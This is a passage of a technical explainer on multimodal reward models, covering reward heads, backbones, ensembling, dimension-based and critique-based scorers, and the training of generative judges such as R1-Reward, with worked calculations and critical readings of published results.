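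Yang and colleagues independently tested reward heads on Molmo2-4B. Averaged over six benchmarks, a two-layer SiLU head scored 64.8%, a linear head 64.0% and a Tanh head 60.5%. They say this matches BaseReward's finding, and SiLU did come first in both studies. But its lead over the linear head was 0.8 points here, compared with 5.3 in BaseReward, and Tanh came last instead of second. A two-layer SiLU head adds almost no computation to a 7-billion-parameter model, so it is a sensible default even if the gain is closer to one point than to five.

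### Two regularization methods that did not help

The Bradley-Terry loss lets both scores in a pair drift upward or downward together. Zhang and colleagues tested a penalty that keeps each pair of scores centred on zero:

total loss = ranking loss + λ × mean of (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 sum to 22.5, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 22.5² ≈ 50.6, far more than the ranking loss of 0.20. Scores of 0.75 and −0.75 have the same difference and no penalty. The model could therefore, in principle, avoid the penalty by shifting its scores, with no loss of accuracy. But in the experiment, performance generally fell as Zhang and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 0.1.

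The paper doesn't explain the decline, but prompts with more than two ranked responses may be a reason. Suppose annotators ranked A above B and B above C, which gives three training pairs. To avoid any penalty, the scores in each pair must sum to zero. This is only possible if all three scores are zero, which destroys the ranking. The default training data include MM-RLHF and VLFeedback, which have several responses per prompt, so the penalty may have pushed the scores of good and bad responses closer together.

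The other method, length normalization, aims to reduce the bias towards long responses. It divides each score by the logarithm of the response's length before calculating the loss:

normalised r = r / log(length + 1)

With natural logarithms, a score of 6.0 becomes 1.30 for a response of length 100 and 1.00 for one of length 400. But a score of −6.0 becomes −1.30 and −1.00 at those lengths, so the longer response scores higher. The formula penalises length only when scores are positive, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine where zero lies. Length normalization brought no improvement over the plain loss, and BaseReward uses neither method.

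This experiment measured accuracy on benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether normalization would stop a policy from learning to write longer responses. Some protection against this may still be necessary. Li, Fan and colleagues found that length affected their heads' scores in opposite directions in the 2- and 8-billion-parameter models, although both were trained on the same data. Zang and colleagues dealt with length by filtering their preference pairs, without changing the score formula.

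### Backbone and size

Zhang and colleagues compared backbones from two families, InternVL and Qwen-VL. Their published multimodal average counts MM-RLHF-RewardBench twice, once for accuracy and once for Acc+, so this 46-prompt benchmark has as much weight as the other two combined. The table also includes an average that counts each benchmark's accuracy once.

| Backbone | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Published average | Each benchmark once | Text average |
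|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 67.0 | 52.7 | 77.8 | 62.9 | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 73.8 | 66.4 | 83.0 | 71.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.8 | 67.7 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.1 | 66.2 | 91.8 | 77.9 | 76.4 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.8 | 67.1 | 93.5 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.8 | 70.5 | 92.9 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 69.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 8.1 points higher than InternVL3-8B on the published average, or 4.7 points higher if each benchmark is counted once. Even the smaller lead may be too large, because Zhang and colleagues seem to have tested the two model families on different sets of pairs from MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The Qwen scores are consistent with the usual 170 pairs from 46 prompts, but the InternVL scores are consistent with 153 pairs from 37 prompts. On the other two benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B leads by 5.0 points on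 VL-RewardBench and trails by 0.6 on Multimodal RewardBench.

On text, InternVL3-8B is ahead by 13.8 points. Part of this gap comes from the Qwen model's 50.2% on RM-Bench, a text benchmark where random guessing scores 50%. In the comparison of datasets, what appears to be the same model scored 65.8% on RM-Bench. When Zhang and colleagues later trained both backbones on seven datasets, InternVL3-8B averaged 81.1% on text and Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 74.8%. InternVL3-8B was better on text both times, but the size of its lead depends on the training data or on details the paper leaves out.

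The effect of size is clearer when each benchmark counts once. Qwen2.5-VL gains 3.7 points between 3 and 7 billion parameters and another 2.0 between 7 and 32 billion. The published average shows gains of 2.3 and 0.9 because Acc+ fell by one prompt out of 46 at each step. InternVL3 gains a lot between 1 and 2 billion parameters but only a point between 2 and 8 billion. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters are the efficient choice. That seems fair for reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to score every response the policy generates and a model with more than four times the parameters needs roughly four times as much compute. They did not test backbones of 72 billion parameters or more.

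Reward models built on backbones of the same size can also differ widely in accuracy. Yang and colleagues used the same 73,000 examples to train ordinary reward models, which score one response at a time, on Molmo2-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. The Molmo2 model averaged 54.0% over six benchmarks and the Qwen3-VL model averaged 63.0%. A developer would therefore learn more from trying a second backbone than from trying a third or fourth reward head.

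### Averaging several models

If two reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores can cancel some of the errors. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on the same seven datasets and averaged the two scores for each response. If one model scores response A 1.0 higher than response B, and the other scores B 0.4 higher than A, the average favours A by 0.3. When the two models disagree, the average therefore follows the one with the larger margin.

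They also tried two weighted averages. One weighted each model by its accuracy on 1,000 examples drawn from the training datasets, and the other by its average margin between chosen and rejected responses on those examples.

| | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Multimodal average | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | 79.9 | 90.6 | 72.6 | 81.0 | 74.8 |
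| InternVL3-8B alone | 79.9 | 87.8 | 66.7 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Weighted by accuracy | 81.4 | 91.2 | 71.0 | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| Weighted by margin | 81.4 | 88.8 | 71.0 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| Plain average | 83.4 | 92.9 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 80.7 |

The plain average did best, with 82.6% against 81.0% for the better single model. Weighting by margin did worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone, although Zhang and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across all the methods. A model with wide margins already has more influence on a plain average, so weighting by margin counts its confidence twice. The weak result for weighting by accuracy is harder to explain, because two models with accuracies of 90% and 80% would get weights of 0.53 and 0.47, which should give almost the same verdicts as a plain average.

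Plain averaging gained 3.5 points on VL-RewardBench, but it did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone on Multimodal RewardBench and slightly worse than InternVL3-8B alone on text. The combined model is reasonably good at both multimodal and text tasks, but it requires running two backbones. Adding a text-only reward model raised the text average to 82.7% and left the multimodal average unchanged.

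For the final BaseReward, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the two-layer SiLU head and no regularization, and trained it on 64 H100 processors. They also trained a second model, based on Qwen2-VL-7B. Combining the two in an ensemble raised accuracy by 2.2 points on VL-RewardBench, 1.2 on MM-RLHF-RewardBench and 0.8 on Multimodal RewardBench. In their reinforcement learning experiments, they used only the single model to save computation.

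### What one number hides

A response that miscounts the people in a photograph and a response that counts them correctly but draws the wrong conclusion may both get a score of 1.2. To fix the policy, a developer would need to know which fault it has, because the first calls for better perception and the second for better reasoning.

The model may also have learned to prefer responses for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry training fits patterns across the whole dataset. If chosen responses tend to be more detailed or more polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even for prompts where they are irrelevant. Benchmark accuracy won't necessarily reveal this. Li, Fan and colleagues split a set of altered captions in half by whether CLIP, an older model for matching images with text, could detect the alteration,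 then trained one head on each half. The heads had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations.

A single score also hides disagreement between people. If half of the annotators prefer A and half prefer B, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the two scores together, just as it would if everyone found the responses equally good. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes an alternative head that produces a range of possible scores. For one contested response, 100 draws from this head formed several separate clusters, while an ordinary scalar reward model gave the same score every time. This is a single text example, and it doesn't show that the clusters match the views of real groups of people.

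Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, tried to make the score easier to interpret without generating any text. Their model, VL-MDR, scores 21 aspects of quality, such as object counting, object location, geometry and privacy, and combines the ones that matter for the prompt. It is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the vision encoder and projector frozen, and has three heads in place of one:

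1. A selection head takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, estimates how relevant each dimension is, and keeps the top three.
2. A weighting head uses the same hidden state to produce a number u for each dimension. The weight of a selected dimension is e^u divided by the sum of e^u over the three selected dimensions, so the weights add up to 1.
3. A scoring head takes the hidden state at the last token of the response and produces a score s for each dimension.

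The final reward is the weighted sum over the selected dimensions:

R = sum of weight × sigmoid(s)

Suppose a user asks how many red cars are in a photograph, and the model selects counting, location and attributes, with weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A response that scores 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0 on these dimensions gets a reward of 0.72. Another response that differs only in its counting score, −2.0, gets 0.34, and a developer can see that counting caused the drop. The dimensions and weights depend only on the prompt, so they are the same for every response to it.

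The training data are about 321,000 preference pairs. Three large MLLMs chose the relevant dimensions for each pair and judged which response was better on each one. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if all three models agreed with the original label on the overall winner. The loss trains the selection of dimensions, the separate scores and the final reward together. For the scores and the reward, it uses a margin of 0.3 instead of the Bradley-Terry formula, so a pair has no further effect once the better response leads by that much.

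In an ablation on 200,000 pairs, Chen and colleagues compared the full design with simpler versions:

| Version | VL-RewardBench, overall | VL-RewardBench, macro |
|---|---|---|
| One scalar score | 64.6% | 60.9% |
| 7 broad dimensions | 67.1% | 64.2% |
| 21 dimensions, no preference labels for each dimension | 68.7% | 65.9% |
| 21 dimensions, no selection | 69.8% | 68.5% |
| Full VL-MDR | 70.8% | 70.0% |

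The full VL-MDR beat its scalar version by 6.3 points, and still led by 4.2 points when trained without labels for which response was better on each dimension. Much of the gain may therefore come from the larger heads, which have 17.9 million parameters, or from learning to recognise the type of question. The scalar version is also a weak baseline. With the same backbone and a similar number of pairs, though not the same ones, BaseReward's linear head scored 71.2%, slightly more than the full VL-MDR in this ablation.

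When trained on all its data, VL-MDR scored 73.1% on VL-RewardBench, about the same as Skywork-VL Reward, and its macro accuracy was three points higher. Chen and colleagues did not compare it with BaseReward, which was trained on nearly nine times as many pairs, scores 82.2% on VL-RewardBench and also leads on the other two benchmarks. The reason to use VL-MDR is therefore the extra information it provides, which takes little extra compute. Judging all of VL-RewardBench took 0.218 GPU-hours, compared with 0.216 for Skywork-VL Reward.

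It is less clear how far developers can trust the separate scores. The ablation measures only the final verdict, so it doesn't test whether the counting score reflects counting. In the data before filtering, all three dimension judgments matched the overall preference for 64% of the pairs. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of reliable labels, but it could also mean that the judges chose an overall winner and then favoured it on every dimension. Some dimensions also have very little data. Code makes up 0.1% of the dimension labels, and VL-MDR's accuracy on the coding pairs of Multimodal RewardBench is 45.2%, below chance.

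## How does a critic-based reward model work?

A critic-based reward model writes a critique of a response before scoring it. The critique can cover any fault, such as a misread road sign, whereas VL-MDR uses 21 fixed dimensions. Critiquing before scoring came from research on text-only models. The main multimodal example is MM-RLHF-Reward, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues released in February 2025 with the MM-RLHF dataset.

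### Text-only predecessors

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model extra input in the form of critiques written by a separate language model. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained a single model, CLoud, to write the critique and then score the response. On RewardBench, a text benchmark, CLoud beat naive reward models by 4.65 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 with 70 billion. Its training critiques came from a model with 405 billion parameters.

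Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, did not use the larger model. Their method, Critic-RM, first appeared in November 2024. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote ten critiques of every response, each with a grade from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues kept a preference pair only if the average grades agreed with the human label. The model then either merged the critiques into summaries or picked the best two.

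They also retrained the earlier designs on the same backbone and preference data. A naive model scored 86.4% on RewardBench, Ye and colleagues' design 87.3%, CLoud 87.6%, and the two versions of Critic-RM 89.6% and 90.5%. Critiques alone therefore added about one point, and most of Critic-RM's gain came from selecting good critiques and changing the training schedule.

### Two heads and two losses

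MM-RLHF-Reward starts from LLaVA-OneVision-7B. It keeps the layer that predicts the next token as a critique head and adds a scoring head. Scoring a response takes three steps:

1. The backbone processes the image, the prompt and the response.
2. The critique head writes a critique, one token at a time.
3. The scoring head calculates a number from the prompt, the response and the critique.

Suppose a photograph shows two red cars and an orange one, and the response counts three red cars. The model might write in its critique that one of the cars is orange, and the scoring head should then give the response a low score. The model critiques and scores any competing response separately.

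For training, each response comes with a reference critique. The critique head learns to reproduce it through the same kind of loss as in fine-tuning on worked examples:

critique loss = −sum of log P(token | prompt, response, earlier tokens of the critique)

The sum runs over the tokens of the critique. If the model gives the three tokens of a very short critique probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. The scoring head learns from the Bradley-Terry loss, with the critique as an additional input:

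scoring loss = −log sigmoid(r(prompt, chosen, its critique) − r(prompt, rejected, its critique))

Zhang, Yu and colleagues add the two losses and train both heads together, with the vision encoder frozen:

total loss = critique loss + scoring loss

An unweighted sum of the two losses does not necessarily give the two tasks equal influence. A 200-token critique with an average loss of 1 per token adds 200 to the sum, while a scoring head that gives both responses the same score adds 0.69. Averaging the critique loss over tokens, a common practice, would bring the two amounts closer together.

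Yu and colleagues trained only on critiques in the first of two passes through the data. During the second pass, they steadily lowered the weight of the critique loss from 1 to 0.1 and raised the weight of the scoring loss from 0 to 0.9. Accuracy was lower when they kept the weights constant or trained the model to score first. They attribute this to overfitting, since a scoring head soon overfits, whereas critique writing benefits from repeated training.

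### Where the critiques come from

Zhang, Yu and colleagues grouped the images from about 10 million examples into 100 clusters by visual similarity, then sampled from every cluster to keep the selection varied. This gave them 29,997 prompts: 9,575 that call for long answers, 12,063 for short answers, 2,125 multiple-choice questions, 4,235 about videos and 1,999 on safety. Four MLLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered the image and safety prompts, and three answered the video prompts. Ranking four responses to the same prompt gives up to six preference pairs.

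Annotators rated each response for visual faithfulness, helpfulness and ethics on five-level scales and briefly explained each score. They then ranked the responses and explained the ranking. Eight researchers checked the work and had weak annotations redone. Annotating an image question with a long answer took more than eight minutes on average.

If all the responses were equally poor, the annotators wrote a correct answer themselves, and if all were equally good, they made a worse one by inserting errors. A reward model may be able to recognise the altered response by its wording. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that a reward model could also use the style of the stronger models as a shortcut, because the same few models answered every prompt and the stronger ones often produced the chosen responses.

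The annotators' reasons were accurate but terse, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that training on them directly brought little improvement, so they had GPT-4o expand each reason into a fuller critique. They told GPT-4o to keep the strengths and weaknesses the annotator had named, to avoid speculation and not to answer the question itself. They don't report how often GPT-4o added something new anyway.

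### Different critiques in training and in use

Teacher forcing usually means giving a language model the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict the next one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues apply the idea to the scoring head, giving it reference critiques throughout training to protect it from the poor critiques that the model writes early on. New responses have no reference critiques, so after training the scoring head relies on the model's own.

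This mismatch is likely to cause errors. The same people wrote the reasons and ranked the responses, so a reference critique that describes an answer as wrong almost reveals the label. A scoring head could reach a low loss just by detecting whether the critique sounds favourable. In use, its score would then depend on the critique's tone even when the critique was mistaken.

Ankner and colleagues normally train their text-only model to write critiques, have it write new ones for the whole training set, and then train the scoring head on these. When they trained the scoring head on the reference critiques instead, RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.03 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's loss was larger than the 4.65 points it had gained over a naive reward model.

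The mismatch also hurt best-of-16 selection, which Ankner and colleagues measured by how often the selected response beat an answer from a 70-billion-parameter model. Training on reference critiques lowered this win rate by 3.31 points for the smaller model and 1.56 for the larger. These losses were larger than the gains from using CLoud instead of a naive reward model, which were 1.84 and 0.89 points.

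Zhang, Yu and colleagues did not try training the scoring head on the model's own critiques. Their reference critiques came from people, so the size of the loss could differ, but training on the model's own critiques requires no new annotation and seems the most obvious improvement.

### What the critiques contribute

Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared four versions on the 170 pairs of MM-RLHF-RewardBench. They apparently trained these versions on a fifth of the data, as in their other ablations. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the Acc+ column.

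| Version | Overall | Acc+ | Long | Video | Multiple choice | Short | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring head alone | 75 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 79 | 69 |
| Trained on short human critiques | 79 | 57 | 92 | 80 | 83 | 68 | 69 |
| Trained on expanded critiques | 85 | 67 | 100 | 92 | 93 | 71 | 66 |
| Human critiques supplied at test time | 93 | 87 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 69 |

Training on expanded critiques raised accuracy by 10 points and Acc+ by 17. Nearly all of the gain came from long answers (11 more correct pairs) and videos (five or six more). On short answers, the model got three fewer pairs right. A plausible reason is that a long answer contains many claims, which the model can check one by one as it writes its critique, while a short answer contains little to discuss.

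The overall figures in the first row don't match its category scores, which combine to about 77% accuracy and 57% Acc+. The other rows are consistent. If the category scores are correct, training on short human critiques helped the model get only three or four more pairs right and did not improve Acc+. That would fit the finding that terse reasons helped little. Expanding the critiques then helped it get another ten pairs and five of the 46 prompts right, a moderate gain for one training run on a small benchmark.

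It is also unclear why expansion helped. If GPT-4o added no information, as instructed, the gain must come from the form of the critiques, perhaps because longer text gives the model more steps to reach a judgment. If GPT-4o added information, some of the gain comes from copying GPT-4o's judgment.

In the last row, the scoring head received the annotators' critiques during the test. A reward model in actual use can't rely on such critiques, because a person would have to assess every new response first, making the reward model unnecessary. The result is an upper bound in the sense that it estimates how well this scoring head could do if the model wrote critiques as good as the annotators'.

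Supplying human critiques corrected a net 14 pairs, ten of them with short answers. The model's own critiques are therefore the main bottleneck for those pairs. Some of the 14 errors may instead come from the mismatch between training and use, since the human critiques were closer to what the scoring head was trained on. The experiment can't separate the two causes.

Even with human critiques, the model got only 22 of 32 safety pairs and one of six safety prompts right. These pairs account for ten of the 12 remaining errors. Better critiques from the model would therefore probably not help. Either the annotators' comments on safety leave out what decided the ranking, or the scoring head doesn't use them properly.

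Zhang, Yu and colleagues also found that averaging the scores from several sampled critiques of each response lowered accuracy, which they attribute to occasional inaccurate critiques. For example, if four critiques of a good response lead to scores of 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and −3.0, the average is 0.75, and a worse response that consistently scores 1.0 ranks higher. Averaging helps only if it removes more error than it introduces. On text, Ankner and colleagues found gains of at most 0.70 points, and only on reasoning tasks. Yu and colleagues gained 0.5 to 0.9 points by averaging over 32 critiques, which takes about 32 times as much computation as generating one.

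### Does the critique explain the score?

The critique doesn't necessarily give the reasons for the score. The scoring head also receives the prompt and the response, so the score can depend on a feature that the critique never mentions, such as length. The scoring loss trains the head to rank responses correctly, but it includes no penalty for scores that don't follow from the critique.

The ablation offers some indirect evidence. Replacing the model's critiques with human ones changed many verdicts on short answers, so the critique clearly affects the score there. On safety, the same replacement changed the total by only one pair. A more direct test would be to change one claim in a critique, keep everything else the same and measure how much the score changes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report no such test.

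A critique can be useful even if it doesn't fully explain the score. Yu and colleagues gave critiques to an 8-billion-parameter model and asked it to correct faulty answers. It reached 74% accuracy with critiques from Critic-RM and 67% with critiques from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the model from which they had built Critic-RM. The benchmark *MM-CRITIC* (2025) also evaluates critiques themselves, using a judge to grade each multimodal critique against a reference critique set at 8 points out of 10. But *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the critiques in CLoud and Critic-RM as mainly a by-product of the reward, with little practical advice on how to improve a response.

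### Strengths, costs and successors

The best argument for the design is that it uses information other reward models discard. An annotator who spends eight minutes on a question can explain what is wrong with a response, but a naive reward model learns only which response the annotator preferred. Developers can also read the critiques to look for recurring mistakes, even if they can't be sure that a given critique caused the score.

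However, human critiques are expensive to collect, and writing a critique for every response slows down scoring. Poor critiques pass errors on to the score and, Yu and colleagues warn, may also amplify biases in the data. For their BaseReward comparison, Zhang and colleagues retrained the design on critiques written by GPT-4o. They acknowledge that the original did slightly better with human critiques but consider these hard to scale up.

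MM-RLHF-Reward also did much worse outside its own dataset. It beat GPT-4o by 85% to 74% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, but its overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 50.2%, no better than guessing, while GPT-4o and the naive IXC-2.5-Reward both scored 65.8%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe it as equal to or better than GPT-4o on both benchmarks. The models had different backbones and training data, so these results don't prove that the design is at fault, but they do show that human critiques were not enough to make the model reliable on unfamiliar pairs.

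The design has had few direct successors. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list MM-RLHF-Reward as the only model of this type in their comparison and consider its results unsatisfactory. Later research has kept the interest in critiques but mostly dropped the step in which a critique feeds into a scoring head:

- *Rationale Matters* (2026) trains a generative multimodal reward model and uses a second model as a proxy to guide its critiques. Its versions score between 73.1% and 75.0% on VL-RewardBench.
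- *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) replaces free-form assessment of generated images with explicit criteria written for each prompt.
- *ReasonEdit* (2026) keeps a scoring head but uses it to grade critiques of edited images for logic, accuracy and usefulness. These grades then serve as rewards for training a model that evaluates image edits.

Human critiques also remain valuable as training data. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained experts critiqued model-written video captions, explaining what was wrong or missing and how to fix it. In the paper's ablations, models trained on the critiques did better when the critiques were accurate, complete and constructive.

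Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, found a way to use a small number of human critiques for text-only generative reward models. They had 12,000 examples with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference label. With two possible verdicts, a model can easily pick the right response for a bad reason, and training on the verdict alone then reinforces the bad reason. They therefore trained a second model to list the points that a good critique should cover and to check each one. If a critique covers m points correctly, misses u and gets e wrong, its quality is

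q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique with four correct points, two missing and one wrong gets 8/12, or 0.67. The reward model gets this bonus only if its verdict is also correct. The second model runs only during training, so the checks add no computation when the reward model is later used.

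## How does a generative reward model work?

Generative reward models, which give their verdicts as text, differ mainly in how they are trained. Some are ordinary MLLMs that are prompted to give a verdict, with no special training. Others are trained either to output only "1" or "2" or to reason at length before giving a verdict.

### Prompting an untrained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reproduces an influential prompt for judging text chatbots. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, lists qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format. It also instructs the model to ignore the order and length of the responses and the names of the assistants, though these may still bias its verdict. To reduce the effect of response order, Li and colleagues had each judge on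 VL-RewardBench compare every pair several times with the responses in random order, and used the majority verdict.

Accuracy varies widely between models. GPT-4o scored 65.8% on VL-RewardBench, but Zhang, Lu and colleagues list two small open models, SliME and VITA-1.5, at 19.0% and 16.5%. The benchmark's difficulty can't fully explain these low scores, because the same two models scored 17.1% and 20.6% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which doesn't select for hard pairs. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so these models probably often failed to give a usable verdict. Zhang and colleagues note in the BaseReward paper that prompting depends heavily on how well a model follows instructions.

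### A verdict in one token

The simplest way to train a judge is to treat the verdict as an ordinary next token. *GRAM* (2025) describes this method for text-only models. The model reads both responses and learns to make the token for the better one more probable. If annotators preferred response 1, the loss is

loss = −log P("1" | prompt, response 1, response 2)

Suppose the output layer gives the tokens "1" and "2" the values z₁ and z₂, and every other token has negligible probability. Then

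P("1") = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂) = sigmoid(z₁ − z₂)

The loss therefore has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. But a naive reward model scores each response separately, while the judge computes z₁ and z₂ in a single pass over both responses. It can therefore detect, for example, that two long descriptions differ only in the colour of a car.

The probability also shows how confident the model is. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 for "1" lead to the same verdict, but 0.95 indicates much more confidence. GRAM compares each new response with a reference response and uses the probability that the new one is better as a reward between 0 and 1.

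The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a multimodal judge of this kind. The judge computes the probabilities with the responses in both orders to counter position bias. The developers found it more robust and accurate than a Bradley-Terry reward model.

### LLaVA-Critic and UnifiedReward

*LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first open MLLM intended as a general judge of multimodal responses. Of its 113,000 training samples, about 73,000 train it to score a single response, using scores and justifications from GPT-4o. The other 40,000, including 5,000 ties, train it to judge which of two responses is better. Those preferences came from existing datasets, and GPT-4o wrote only the reasons for them.

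LLaVA-Critic learns to reproduce both the judgment and the justification. The pairwise samples state which response is better and then give the reason, so the reason can't change the verdict. In this mode, LLaVA-Critic is closer to a single-token judge with an explanation attached than to a model that reasons before giving a verdict.

Xiong and colleagues measured much of LLaVA-Critic's quality by its agreement with GPT-4o on 14,174 responses. GPT-4o also wrote the training scores, so high agreement mainly shows that LLaVA-Critic imitates GPT-4o well. VL-RewardBench is a more independent test. LLaVA-Critic scores 46.9% on it, well above the 29.6% of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an MLLM without judge training, but far below GPT-4o (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025, *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*).

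Wang, Zang and colleagues built UnifiedReward, which judges answers about an image or video in understanding tasks, and images or videos that another model has made from a caption in generation tasks. They combined existing datasets into about 88,000 comparisons and 148,000 single scores. For comparisons, the model learns to write a fixed sentence identifying the better item. For single scores, they kept each dataset's scale and adjusted the prompt to match.

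The model can build training pairs for DPO by both comparing and scoring outputs. Given ten candidate outputs, it first compares them in five pairs, which produces five winners and five losers. It then scores all ten separately. The highest-scoring winner becomes the chosen output, and the lowest-scoring loser becomes the rejected one.

Training LLaVA-OneVision-7B on all the tasks together raised its VL-RewardBench score to 66.1%, from 47.4% with image-understanding data alone. When Wang, Zang and colleagues trained the single-task model for as many steps as UnifiedReward, it reached only 49.0%. Longer training therefore does not explain the gain, but the additional data might, because the longer run repeated the same 50,000 samples.

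Their data-balance experiment offers better evidence. A model trained on a mixture of 40,000 samples, only 10,000 of them on image understanding, reached 58.1%. It beat the single-task model despite using less data in total, so task variety does seem to matter. The backbone matters about as much, since the same recipe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 77.7%.

### R1-Reward's two training stages

R1-Reward (May 2025), which Zhang, Lu and colleagues built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, must write a detailed comparison of two responses before it outputs "1" or "2" to indicate the better one. It cannot declare a tie. They trained it on about 200,000 pairs and balanced the position of the better response, so the model could gain nothing by always choosing the first.

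R1-Reward began with a supervised "cold start" because reinforcement learning directly on the untrained MLLM gave poor and unstable results. GPT-4o received the same prompt for every pair and had up to three attempts to reach the labelled verdict. R1-Reward then learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning and verdicts in one pass through the data, which took about eight hours on four H800 processors.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, with R1-Reward as the policy. The model wrote a comparison and a verdict, and a rule checked the verdict against the label. This stage used only pairs for which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts or had failed all three. It ran for five passes and took 12 hours.

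This is a reasonable way to find hard pairs, but it has two weaknesses. Zhang, Lu and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature to 0, which makes its output nearly deterministic, so a second attempt should mostly repeat the first. Also, if a pair is mislabelled, a good judge will keep "failing" on it, so the hard set probably contains a disproportionate number of labelling errors.

### Why standard training collapsed

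Zhang, Lu and colleagues first tried Reinforce++, an algorithm closely related to PPO. Around step 150, the loss stopped being a valid number and the model filled its maximum output length with garbled text. They traced the instability to two calculations.

The first is the normalization of advantages, which uses the same formula as GRPO but takes the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch. With only two possible answers, the model soon gets most pairs right, and the rewards in a batch become nearly identical. Suppose a batch contains 255 correct verdicts with a reward of 1 and one wrong verdict with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.996 and the standard deviation 0.0624, so

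advantage of the wrong verdict = (0 − 0.996) / 0.0624 ≈ −16

advantage of each correct verdict = (1 − 0.996) / 0.0624 ≈ 0.06

The single error has as much weight as the 255 correct verdicts combined. If its label is wrong, training pushes the model strongly away from a good judgment.

This problem is worse in larger batches, because one wrong verdict among n gets an advantage of −√(n − 1). That is about −16 for a batch of 256 but −2.6 for a group of eight. GRPO normalizes within such small groups, so the problem affects it much less.

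The remedy is a filter that sets to zero any advantage more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the example, it removes the wrong verdict and keeps the 255 correct ones. The filter also has a side effect that Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't discuss. Once the model gets more than about 90% of a batch right, the filter discards every error, and the model learns only from its correct verdicts. This is because, with k errors in a batch of 256, each error has an advantage of −√((256 − k) / k), which is below −3 whenever k is 25 or less. The exact threshold would differ in practice, because R1-Reward's full reward takes more than two values.

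The second calculation is the probability ratio. PPO and its relatives reuse responses from a slightly older version of the model, so they weight each token by how much its probability has changed since then:

ratio = P_new(token) / P_old(token) = e^(log P_new − log P_old)

For a token with advantage A, the loss is

loss = −min(ratio × A, clipped ratio × A)

The clipped ratio stays close to 1, typically between 0.8 and 1.2. This protects training when A is positive, because the minimum then limits the benefit of a large ratio. When A is negative and the ratio is large, the minimum selects the unclipped product because it is more negative.

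Zhang, Lu and colleagues give the example of a token whose log probability rises from −10 to −0.1. The ratio of its new probability to its old one is e^9.9, or about 19,930. With an advantage of −1, the token's loss is the same number, while a token whose probability has hardly changed contributes about 1. Larger gaps can produce numbers too big for the computer to represent. Such gaps are more likely when developers remove the penalty for drifting from the starting model or make several updates on the same batch.

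To prevent this, Pre-Clip limits the difference in log probabilities before exponentiating it, which keeps the ratio between 0.001 and 1,000. At the limit, a token's loss can be as large as 1,000, but a small change to the model doesn't alter it, so the token has no effect on the update.

### When the reasoning and the verdict disagree

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also found that R1-Reward's reasoning sometimes favored response 2 even though its final answer was "1". The rule rewarded only the verdict, so training could reinforce bad reasoning, the same problem that EnGRICH addresses for text-only judges. Because the reasoning didn't affect the reward, it could eventually degrade into repetition or noise.

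They therefore added a referee, an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which checks whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. The complete reward is

reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each of the three terms is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails. For outputs in the correct format, the possible rewards are:

| Verdict | Agrees with the reasoning? | Calculation | Reward |
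|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 1 × 1.5 + 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Right | No | 1 × 1 + 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0 × 1.5 + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | No | 0 × 1 + 0.5 | 0.5 |

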